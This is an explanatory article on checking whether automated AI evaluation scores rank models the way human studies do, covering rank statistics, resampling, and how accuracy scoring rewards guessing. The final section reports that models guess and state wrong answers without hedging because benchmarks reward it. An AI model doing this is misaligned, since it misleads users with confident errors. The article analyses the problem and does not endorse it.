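# Do automated scores rank AI models as human studies do, and does choosing by the score help people?

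## Human measures, automated scores and the choice between models

Developers and buyers of AI systems often choose between models by an automated score, a number produced without having people judge or use the model. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer its customers' support questions and has six candidate models. Overnight, a program gives each model several hundred old support tickets, grades the replies and calculates a score for each model. The company also has money for one study with about twenty people. It could have all of them try the top-scoring model, to see how customers get on with it. It could divide them among all six models, to learn roughly whether people rank the models as the program did. Or it could skip the study and choose the model with the highest score. Skipping the study makes sense only if the score ranks the models as people would, and if choosing by that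 ranking gives customers the benefit the company wanted for them.

Human studies take time and money, so it is tempting to skip them. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used AI tools that search the web and write reports. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $30 to $40 an hour, so participants' pay alone came to roughly $950 to $1,260, before any recruiting, transcribing or analysis. The sessions examined one system closely, on three questions per person. Studying six systems would take six times as many sessions or a much shallower look at each. New models also keep arriving, and according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, teams with automated tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

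Large firms face the same choice with more candidates. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team picked the model that suggests edits while a programmer types. In the later part of the project, the team took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) every 100 training steps and ran it on 19 test cases. The team ran promising checkpoints on four larger benchmarks, then tested the best of those with colleagues and in human evaluation studies. After that, it ran A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the current one. The project used 223 training runs, each with many checkpoints, and 24 candidates reached an A/B test, so ordinary users never tried most of the checkpoints.

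Other fields faced this problem before chatbots existed. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have long tested systems on fixed sets of documents and queries. Voorhees traces the practice to the Cranfield II experiment of 1963 in the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, and explains in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that such tests give researchers more control and cost less than studies with users. *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) examined whether gains on these tests also help real searchers. In machine translation, human evaluation could take months when *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a formula as an "understudy" for human judges. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) later compared formulas of this sort with people's ratings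 of 4,380 translation systems. In topic modelling, which sorts the words of a document collection into themes, researchers scored a model by the probability it gave to unseen text, though they often wanted themes that a reader could make sense of.

### Three kinds of human measure

A human measure is a number that researchers get from people in a study. Most studies of chatbots collect **ratings and choices**. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tools, annotators ranked anonymised reports from seven systems on 30 tasks by factual accuracy, completeness and formatting. Hired annotators can check a report's facts and layout but can only guess what the person who asked the question needed. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, participants instead rated answers to questions they had brought themselves. Choices can also come from ordinary use. Gong and colleagues count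 how many suggestions programmers accept, dismiss or ignore, and how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

Some studies measure people's **performance with the model** rather than their opinion of it. Participants do a task with the system, and the researchers score how well they did. Hersh and colleagues had people use a search engine to find instances of a topic and measured what they found. For the support chatbot, the measure would be the share of customers who get their problem solved. In a nearly identical example, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) counts a problem as resolved if the customer neither goes on to a human agent nor makes contact again within seven days.

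The remaining kind of measure covers people's **learning, beliefs or well-being afterwards**, when they are no longer using the model. For example, a student might revise with a chatbot for a month and then sit an exam without it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of skill, over-reliance, weaker critical thinking and emotional dependence among the effects that researchers have looked for. These measures take the longest to collect because time has to pass between use and measurement. Performance with the model can't safely replace them, since a chatbot that writes a student's essay may well raise the mark while teaching the student nothing.

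### Four kinds of automated score

People nearly always contribute to an automated score by writing the exam questions, reference answers or grading instructions. They only do this once, so scoring another model takes little or none of their time.

**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of fixed test items that a model gets right. The best-known example, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Items can also be tasks that a program checks. For example, one benchmark that Gong and colleagues use removes a stretch of code, has the model fill the gap, and runs tests on the result. The score is the percentage of gaps the model fills correctly on its first attempt.

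A score based on **similarity to a reference text** compares the model's output with something a person wrote. BLEU, the formula that Papineni and colleagues proposed for translation, works on runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length it takes the share of the runs in the machine's translation that also occur in a human translation. A run earns credit only as often as it occurs in one human version, which stops a system from scoring well by repetition: the output "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", gets 2/7 for single words instead of 7/7. Calling the four shares p₁ to p₄, the score is

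BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the machine's text is longer than the human text and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the lengths of the machine's text and the human text over the whole test set. Without it, a system could output two safe words and get full marks for both words. Researchers still use word overlap to evaluate chatbots. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, researchers computed BLEU and a related overlap measure, ROUGE, on 32 questions with expert-written answers.

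An **LLM judge** is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. A developer can give the judge a list of criteria or a reference answer, have it choose between two answers, or combine the verdicts of several judges. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), LLM judges and human judges both scored 17 models on their answers to a set of questions about literary and linguistic analysis. Developers can also score models with a model trained to predict what users will do. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained one on logs of Meta's assistant to estimate whether a user would come back for a new session within six hours, and applied it to each candidate model's responses in 4,832 fixed conversations.

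Support, tutoring and companionship run over many turns, and a fixed list of questions captures little of that. The fourth kind is therefore **behaviour scored in conversations with a simulated user**, a language model that plays the part of a person. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the simulated user a teenage or adult persona and a scenario, and let it talk with the model under test for six turns. An LLM judge then checks the transcript for one behaviour from a list of 809. They ran 48,540 conversations with ten models. Some outcomes can be checked without a judge. If the simulated customer wants to book a flight, a program can look for the reservation in the database, which is better evidence than the chatbot saying it made one.

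### The intended outcome and the direction of a score

The intended outcome is the effect on people that a model is chosen to achieve. For the support chatbot, that is presumably getting customers' problems solved. A human measure may not capture this. If the company asked customers how much they liked the conversation, a polite chatbot with wrong answers might do well. The experiments in Li and colleagues measure engagement, which includes people coming back. Some firms may want exactly that, but a customer who comes back to a support desk the same afternoon may still have the same problem. Agreement between a score and a human measure is therefore useful only to the extent that the human measure reflects the intended outcome.

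The direction of a score, which some papers call polarity, is whether more of the measured behaviour is desirable or undesirable. Readers need to know it to interpret any comparison. *PersistBench* (2026) tests what chatbots do with long-term memories of their users. The automated score is a failure rate, so higher is worse. The human measure is an Elo rating, which rises when annotators prefer a model's answers, so higher is better. A strong negative correlation between the two would therefore mean that they agree. Kocmi and colleagues avoid this confusion by negating error measures before making comparisons. A benchmark can also mix directions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues mark each behaviour on their list as beneficial and should be present, or harmful and should be absent.

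Some measures, such as how often a coding assistant makes no suggestion, can't be read as good or bad without context. Gong and colleagues split these cases by whether the programmer had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion at the same point. Making no suggestion is probably good if the programmer had rejected the earlier one, and probably bad if they had accepted it.

### Four claims of validity

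"The score is valid" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from proving one of them and then acting on another. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, sorts the possible claims into four types by what each compares.

| Claim | What it compares | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output level | Single outputs | People's verdicts on a sample of the outputs that the score graded |
| Across systems | Whole models | A score and a human measure for each of several models |
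| Within a trial | Users in one experiment | Score and outcome for the same users, some with the old version and some with the new |
| Across interventions | Changes to a product | Many past changes, each with its effect on the score and its effect on the outcome |

For the support chatbot, it is easy to check the judge on single replies. Someone reads 200 replies, marks which ones resolve the ticket, and compares the marks with the judge's. This doesn't settle how the score orders whole models. Papineni and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU will often be wrong about single sentences. It penalises the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every human translator happened to write "economy of East Asia". They argue that such errors affect all systems alike and so cancel when averaged over a large test set. Conversely, a judge can be right about most replies and still slightly overrate one model's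 style, which is enough to put two close models in the wrong order.

The company would get evidence across systems by spreading its twenty participants over all six models. It would then have two rankings of the models, one from the human study and one from the automated score. It could summarize their agreement with a statistic such as Kendall's tau, which compares the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order with the number that they put in opposite orders.

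The claim within a trial comes from medicine, where researchers wanted to know when a quick laboratory reading could replace a slow outcome such as survival. In its strict form, the claim requires the score to account for the whole effect of the change, so that among users with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on which version they had. Schultzberg points out that ordinary automated tests can't supply the evidence for this, because the score comes from stored tickets and the outcome from live customers, so no customer has both.

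An intervention is any change to the product, such as a reworded prompt, a new way of looking up documents or a different model. To show that the score is valid across interventions, a team needs a log of past changes that records how far each one moved the score in testing and the outcome among real users. This kind of validity is called trial-level surrogacy in the theory of clinical trials. A single past change is almost useless because nobody can tell whether the relation it shows between score and outcome is typical or a fluke. The past changes also have to resemble the next one. Li and colleagues assembled 489 comparisons of score and outcome changes from 27 experiments, and Gong and colleagues had 20 candidates with a completed A/B test.

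Deciding to ship a change on the score alone requires evidence that changes which raise the score also improve customers' outcomes. Agreement between two rankings is a different kind of evidence. A ranking study compares models that may differ in many ways, and it usually checks the score against people's ratings. Shipping a change replaces the current version with one particular other version, often a similar one, and the aim is a better outcome for customers. Even a score that ranks six vendors' models as raters do could rise after a prompt change that makes replies longer and more thorough, while more customers give up halfway through reading them.

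Replacing the company's present chatbot with the top scorer is also an intervention. A study with twenty people can help show whether the ranking is right, but a study of that size cannot produce a history of past changes. A firm that has run A/B tests for years may have that history if it kept the scores. A first-time buyer has no such history and would have to try the new chatbot on some customers before giving it to all of them.

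## How to compare two rankings of the same models

The company with six candidate chatbots can measure how well the score's ranking matches its participants' ranking in four steps.

1. Fix the direction of both measures, so that a higher number always means a better model. If the score is an error rate, put a minus sign in front of it.
2. Rank the models by each measure, giving 1 to the best.
3. Go through every pair of models. If both rankings put the same model ahead, the pair is concordant. If they put different models ahead, the pair is reversed.
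4. Turn the counts into a statistic.

A set of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the company's six models form 15 pairs. Let P be the number of pairs, C the number that the score and people put in the same order (concordant pairs), and R the number they put in opposite orders (reversed pairs). Pairwise accuracy is C/P, and Kendall's tau is (C − R)/P. Tau equals 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when C and R are equal.

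If neither measure contains a tie, every pair is either concordant or reversed, so R = P − C. Putting this into the formula for tau gives

tau = (C − (P − C))/P = 2C/P − 1 = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

The two statistics therefore carry the same information on different scales, which is easy to forget when a paper reports both. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) reports that GPT-4's grades had a pairwise accuracy of 89.8% for whole translation systems and a tau of 0.36 to 0.38 for single translations. An accuracy of 89.8% corresponds to a tau of about 0.80, so GPT-4 was worse at grading single translations, but by less than a comparison with 0.898 would suggest.

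Spearman's rho also takes account of how far each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Because the differences in rank are squared, one model ranked four places away from its position in the human ranking adds 16 to the sum, while four models that are each one place away add only 4 in total.

Many papers instead report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores themselves, rather than their ranks, follow a straight line. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses invented data to show that r can be higher for noisy scores along a straight line than for perfectly ordered scores along a curve. Someone choosing a model usually cares about the order. In *The LALA Benchmark*, a Qwen judge and the human judges had an r of 0.928 over 17 models but a rho of only 0.819, so r alone would have overstated how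 closely their rankings agreed.

Ranks also don't reflect how harsh a judge is overall. GPT-5.6 Sol, another judge in the same study, mostly gave lower scores than people did, yet it gave 13 of the 17 models the same rank as people did and moved none by more than two places. Harshness can change the ranking only if the judge is harsher on some models than on others. *CESBench* (2026), a test of models on security engineering for connected devices, checks for this by comparing the gap between the judge and a human rater with the score of each of 11 models, and finds no trend.

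### A worked example

In *LifeSearch*, people ranked the reports that seven AI research systems wrote on 30 tasks. An LLM judge produced the automated score by marking each report against a list of about 20 pass-or-fail criteria. The last column below shows how many lower-scoring systems people ranked above each system.

| System | Rank by score | Rank by people | Lower-scoring systems that people preferred |
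|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hy3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Seven systems make 21 pairs. The last column adds up to 2, so there are 2 reversed pairs and 19 concordant ones. Pairwise accuracy is 19/21, or 90%, and tau is (19 − 2)/21 = 0.81. Three systems change rank, by 2, 1 and 1 places. The squares of these changes add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/336 = 0.89.

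Suppose the two reversals were instead at the top of the table, so that the human ranks, in score order, were 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7. There would still be 19 concordant pairs and 2 reversed ones, so tau would still be 0.81. Rho would also stay at 0.89. But a buyer who took the top scorer would get people's third choice. In the real study, that buyer gets people's first choice, and the score misorders only systems the buyer would not have considered. Anyone picking a single model therefore needs the top scorer's human rank as well as tau.

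Tau can also stay the same when different pairs are reversed. On the full benchmark of 203 tasks, Kimi-K3 scores higher than Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than Hy3. Compared with the same human ranking, this order again has two reversals and a tau of 0.81, but the reversed pairs are now Kimi-K3 with Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and Hy3 with GLM-5.2. Only Hy3 and GLM-5.2 are reversed in both versions of the score. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between the two versions.

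### How often luck produces agreement

A score that had nothing to do with people's opinions would be equally likely to put the models in any order. Four models have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so a worthless score matches the human ranking perfectly 1 time in 24. That is too often for comfort. The chance falls quickly as the number of models grows:

| Models | Pairs | Possible orders | Orders with no reversal | Orders with at most two reversals |
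|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 1 | 20 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 1 | 27 |

Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models, 27 have at most two reversals. One has none, and six have one, because there are six pairs of neighbours to swap. The other twenty have two. In ten of these, two separate pairs of neighbours swap, and in the other ten a single model moves two places, as Hy3 does. A score that ranked the models at random would therefore do at least as well as the one in *LifeSearch* about 0.5% of the time. With four models, it would have at most two reversals 9 times in 24.

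These odds assume the researchers tried only one score. A team that tries ten unrelated, worthless scores on four models has about a one-in-three chance that at least one matches the human ranking perfectly. *LifeSearch* compared 11 versions of its judge, but chose among them by accuracy on 402 individual pass-or-fail verdicts rather than by tau, which left little opportunity for luck to raise tau.

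### Ties and near-ties

Two models tie when a measure gives them the same number. Averages over many items rarely tie, but they can when models reach the end of a scale. In *PersistBench*, three of the 18 models failed 100% of the tests for sycophancy, which here means going along with beliefs in the user's stored memories. Another three failed 99.5%, so the benchmark can't order the models within either group.

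Statisticians have several versions of tau for such data. Tau-a keeps the formula (C − R)/P and gives no credit for tied pairs. Tau-b, which is common in statistical software, shrinks the denominator:

tau-b = (C − R) / √((C + R + H)(C + R + S))

H counts the pairs that tie only in the human measure, and S those that tie only in the score. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which tau-b works badly. Suppose people rate six models 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One score gives the same models 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces all the ties and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders six pairs that people rated equal. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a version of pairwise accuracy that also counts a pair as correct if both measures tie. The two scores get 93% and 60% on that measure.

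The better version depends on why people's ratings tie. If customers really are equally happy with four of the chatbots, the company can buy the cheapest, and a score that ranks one of the four far above the others might lead it to waste money. If the four tie only because each had three or four raters, the score may reflect a real difference that the study was too small to detect.

Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so this version of accuracy puts them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and choose the threshold that gives the best agreement with people. That threshold may not work well on new data. For translation from Chinese into English, the best threshold on one year's data worked poorly on the next year's, where ties were nearly twice as common.

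Near-ties are a more frequent problem when comparing whole models. Pairwise accuracy treats a coin-flip difference between two models exactly like an overwhelming one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how sure each measure is about each pair:

SPA = 2/(N(N − 1)) × the sum over all pairs of (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

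N is the number of models. For each pair, pʰ and pᵐ are the p-values from the human ratings and the automated score for the hypothesis that model i is better than model j. To calculate each p-value, a program randomly swaps the two models' results or leaves them alone on each test item, then recalculates the difference between the models' averages. It repeats this 1,000 times, and p is the share of rounds in which model i's lead was at least as large as its actual lead. A p near 0 means model i is clearly better, a p near 1 means model j is, and a p of 0.5 means the measure gives no evidence that either is better.

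If people clearly prefer model i (p = 0.01) and the score clearly ranks model j higher (p = 0.99), the pair contributes 0.02. If people show no clear preference (p = 0.5) but the score clearly ranks one model higher (p = 0.01), the pair contributes 0.51. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give that second pair a 0 or a 1, depending on which model people happened to rate higher.

Soft pairwise accuracy also makes it easier to compare several scores with one another, because it produces fewer ties. With 14 translation systems, pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values, and the 21 scores that Thompson and colleagues compared had just 11 different values among them. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each of the 21 scores a different value. The organisers of an annual competition for translation metrics adopted it in 2024. However, if neither people nor the score can tell any of the models apart, soft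 pairwise accuracy is close to 1, even though the comparison doesn't show whether the score can rank models.

### Allowing for other items, raters and models

The tau from a study would have been different with other test items, other raters or other models. Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate by how much. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some entries appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates tau from the new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these tau values is a 95% interval.

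Resampling the test items shows which parts of the score's ranking are stable. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests for AI agents from records of real use, does this for nine models over 107 small benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples, but the next four models could each have held almost any rank from second to fifth. If people ranked those four differently, up to six pairs could be reversed without clear evidence that the score was wrong. Similarly, *CESBench* compares 11 models and reports no significant difference in 18 of the 55 pairs.

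Resampling should also cover the raters. *Watson &amp; Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test that compares models with people, has 37 questions and a human sample of five. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. Resampling only the people gives an interval from the 93rd to the 100th percentile. Resampling the people, the questions and the model's repeat runs together lowers the bottom end to the 86th. For a model nearer the middle of the range, resampling all three gives an interval from 0 to 91, which is nearly useless. The support company should resample its twenty participants rather than their individual ratings, because one person's ratings all reflect the same tastes.

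If the company will only ever choose among these six models, it doesn't need to resample them. If it hopes to use the score on next year's models, the six are a sample too, and the interval will be much too narrow unless the bootstrap resamples them as well. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested this on systems that summarise texts. They split both the systems and the texts in half, calculated a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. On a dataset of 25 systems, it did so 68% of the time when they resampled only the texts, 80% when they resampled only the systems, and 94% when they resampled both.

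The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, a word-overlap score, the interval for tau on one dataset of 16 systems ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means the score might have misordered as few as 9% of pairs or as many as 54%. Scoring more texts automatically is easy but does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used the whole test set instead of only the texts with human ratings, and this narrowed the intervals from resampling systems by only 1% and 6% on two datasets.

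For seven models a bootstrap over models is crude, since an average resample contains fewer than five different ones. A rough alternative is a standard formula that Deutsch and colleagues also tested. The ends of the 95% interval are

tanh(artanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4)))

For *LifeSearch*, this gives 0.36 to 0.95, or a pairwise accuracy between 68% and 98%. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the formula's intervals for whole systems were too narrow in tests by Deutsch and colleagues. The agreement in *LifeSearch* is unlikely to be luck, but seven systems are too few to tell whether the score would misorder one pair in fifty or one in three.

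Leaving out one model at a time also shows how much the agreement depends on each model. Both reversals in *LifeSearch* involve Hy3, so the two rankings agree perfectly without it. Leaving out any one of the top four systems instead lowers tau to 0.73.

A single unusual model can distort Pearson's r far more. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed a translation competition in which a score called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings for 22 English–German systems. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01, so the score separated terrible systems from the rest but was uninformative about how the other 20 compared. Among the English–Russian systems, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one very bad system, which produced a correlation of −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

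Tau is less sensitive to outliers. Among 22 systems, two outliers that a score places correctly account for 41 of the 231 pairs, so they could raise tau from 0 to only about 0.18. In a set of four models, however, each model is part of half the pairs, so a single outlier can affect tau much more.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure each system's distance from the median human rating. They multiply the median of those distances by 1.483 to get a measure of spread, and set aside any system more than 2.5 times that spread from the median rating. They apply the rule only to human ratings. If people find a model ordinary but its score is extreme, the score is probably wrong, and removing the model would hide the error. It is best to report the result both with and without outliers. *The LALA Benchmark* similarly reports rho with and without two base models, which lack the training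 that turns a language model into an assistant. Removing them changes rho between people and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 0.988 to 0.982.

### How to read a reversal

Suppose the company finds 3 concordant pairs and 12 reversed ones among its six models, which gives a tau of −0.6. One possible explanation is that customers dislike whatever the score rewards, but there are several others to rule out before acting on it.

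The simplest explanation for a negative correlation is that someone forgot to reverse a measure on which lower scores are better. In *PersistBench*, for example, failure rates have correlations of −0.896 and −0.884 with human preference, which indicate agreement because a lower failure rate is better. To check for this mistake, the company can read the definition of each measure, then test a deliberately bad chatbot, such as one that gives every customer the same reply, and confirm that both measures rank it last.

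The agreement in *PersistBench* still needs the same checks as any other. It is based on eight models and 150 ratings by six annotators, or at most about five ratings for each pair of models. GPT-5.2, which people liked best, also has the lowest sycophancy failure rate of the benchmark's 18 models, at 59%, and the next lowest is 82%. It would be useful to know how strong the correlation of −0.884 would be without GPT-5.2.

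A reversal can also come from noise. With six models, a worthless score produces a tau of −0.6 or lower 49 times in 720, or about 7% of the time, and noise is a bigger problem when the models are close in quality. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for groups of four neighbouring German–English systems. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system. The company can check for noise by seeing whether each measure clearly separates the models in the reversed pairs, and by repeating the study with new participants and new tickets. A reversal caused by noise should shrink or disappear in the repeat.

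A third factor, such as model size, can also make one measure rise as the other falls. Suppose that larger models solve more customers' problems but write longer replies, and that the score measures similarity to short reference replies. Across sizes, the score would fall as ratings rose, but among models of the same size it might still rank the more helpful ones higher. Comparing models that match on the suspected factor can test for this. It also helps to check whether the factor affects the score consistently. In *PersistBench*, the larger GPT-OSS model brought irrelevant memories into its answers more often than the smaller one, while two sizes of Llama did so about equally often. Reasoning raised the failure rate for Qwen3 from 76% to 91% but lowered it for Kimi-K2 from 61.5% to 49.5%. Because these effects are inconsistent, neither size nor reasoning is a promising explanation for a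 ranking on that benchmark.

Mixing families of models can make the overall correlation negative even if the score works well within every family. Suppose three models from one vendor have scores of 10, 20 and 30 and ratings of 70, 80 and 90, and three from another vendor have scores of 40, 50 and 60 and ratings of 20, 30 and 40. All six pairs within a vendor are concordant and all nine pairs across vendors are reversed, so tau is 1 within each vendor but −0.2 overall. Something like this may have happened to BLEU, whose correlation with human ratings was low for most of 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the reason may have been strong rule-based translation systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores. A scatter plot with a different colour for each family usually makes the problem obvious, and the company can then calculate tau separately for each family.

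If the reversal remains after all these checks, the score may well reward the wrong behaviour. The company should read the replies on which the score and the participants disagree most, and look for a feature they share. It can then test whether that feature is the cause by changing nothing else. If it suspects padding, for example, it can lengthen fifty replies without adding information, and have both the judge and new participants grade the two versions. If the longer replies get higher scores but lower ratings from participants, padding is at least part of the cause.

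A strong reversal is worth this effort because it is as hard to get by luck as strong agreement. With seven models, only 27 of the 5,040 possible orders leave two or fewer pairs concordant, so a worthless score would rarely produce such a reversal. Something systematic probably links the two measures, even if it is only a missing minus sign. A tau near zero is much less informative. About 62% of the possible orders of seven models have a tau between −0.24 and 0.24, and the rough formula above gives an interval of −0.63 to 0.63 around a tau of zero. The score might be worthless, the models might be too similar, there might be too few raters, or a positive relation within model families might cancel a negative one between them.

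A tau slightly below zero deserves no more attention than one slightly above it. Kocmi and Federmann also tried two older and weaker models, Babbage and Curie, as judges of translation. The models' pairwise accuracy ranged from 35% to 62% depending on the prompt, equivalent to a tau between −0.30 and 0.23. The researchers concluded that both models were close to random guessing and useless for the job.

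If a score is reversed and direction is its only problem, choosing the model with the lowest score works. If noise caused the reversal, the flipped score is noise too. Flipping also fails in the example with two vendors, where the lowest scorer is only people's third choice, and a company that had already settled on one vendor would get that vendor's worst model.

Flipping the score is also risky when it rewards the wrong behaviour, because the opposite extreme may be just as bad. If customers dislike padded replies, the flipped score favours the shortest ones, including an empty reply. *PersistBench* shows that minimising a behaviour that is harmful only in excess can cause a different failure. It tested filtering users' stored memories so that a model saw only those similar enough to the current request. The strictest filter cut the rate at which irrelevant memories affected answers from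 50% to 0%, but raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

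## When a high score is not a good result

A score can rank models consistently and still reward behaviour that nobody wants. A buyer can often discover this without a human study by reading the scoring rule and working out what a model has to do to earn each point. It helps to imagine a model that does as little as possible while still scoring well. If that model would be useless to customers, the buyer shouldn't aim for a high score alone.

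### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The company with the support chatbot gives two models the same 100 questions, each with four possible answers. Model A can answer 60 correctly and guesses on the other 40. Each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, so about 10 are right and 30 are wrong. Model B can answer 65 correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other 35.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
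|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Model B | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65% | 65 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, although Model B can answer more questions without guessing. Wrong and missing answers both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. But a customer who gets the wrong refund deadline may miss the real one, while a customer who gets "I don't know" can ask a human agent. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, Model B scores 65 and Model A scores 40.

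A much smaller penalty is enough to change the order. If each error deducts L points, A's total is 70 − 30L, which falls below 65 when L is more than 1/6. When L is 1/3, a blind guess among four answers scores zero on average, because it gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise. A's total is then 60, the number of questions it answers correctly without guessing.

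Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general rule. Let a right answer earn 1 point, no answer earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

An exam-setter who wants answers only above 50% confidence should deduct 1 point per error, and one who wants 90% confidence should deduct 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets the confidence threshold at zero, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses an LLM judge that scores answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing made-up facts.

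"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes only some invented answers to benchmarks. A model first learns to imitate text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, then by the paper's analysis the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but developers who choose versions by accuracy have a reason not to keep that habit. The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but the proof can't show how much of today's guessing comes from developers following that incentive.

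Real models can score higher on accuracy while making many more errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. O4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but if the percentage wrong is subtracted from the percentage right, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. The newer model comes out ahead with any penalty above 2/49 (about 0.04) of a point per wrong answer, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer is even slightly worse than no answer should prefer it.

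Choosing by accuracy can also lead a team to reject a change that reduces errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers a question twice and gives no answer if its two answers are inconsistent. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced four leading models' errors but also their accuracy, because it discarded some right answers.

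They propose printing the scoring rule in each question. If the penalty for an error is hidden, a model has no sensible basis for choosing when to guess, and the scoring may simply favour whichever model happens to be cautious. When the questions stated the rule, the smaller GPT-5 model that had often left questions unanswered became more accurate than o4-mini.

Some public leaderboards now report guessing separately. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. So developers can greatly reduce guessing even though most benchmarks reward it.

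Artificial Analysis' leaderboard has a different leader for each way of scoring the test. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%, while GPT-6 Astra led 44 to 43 on an index that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have an even lower rate, so buyers need to see accuracy and hallucination rate together; neither is enough alone. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, but that ranking alone does not show which of them guesses more.

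Customers can't easily spot the guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%), but 40% of unhedged answers were wrong too. The researchers also tested models on questions that left out a necessary detail, as customers' questions often do. Models stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer them.

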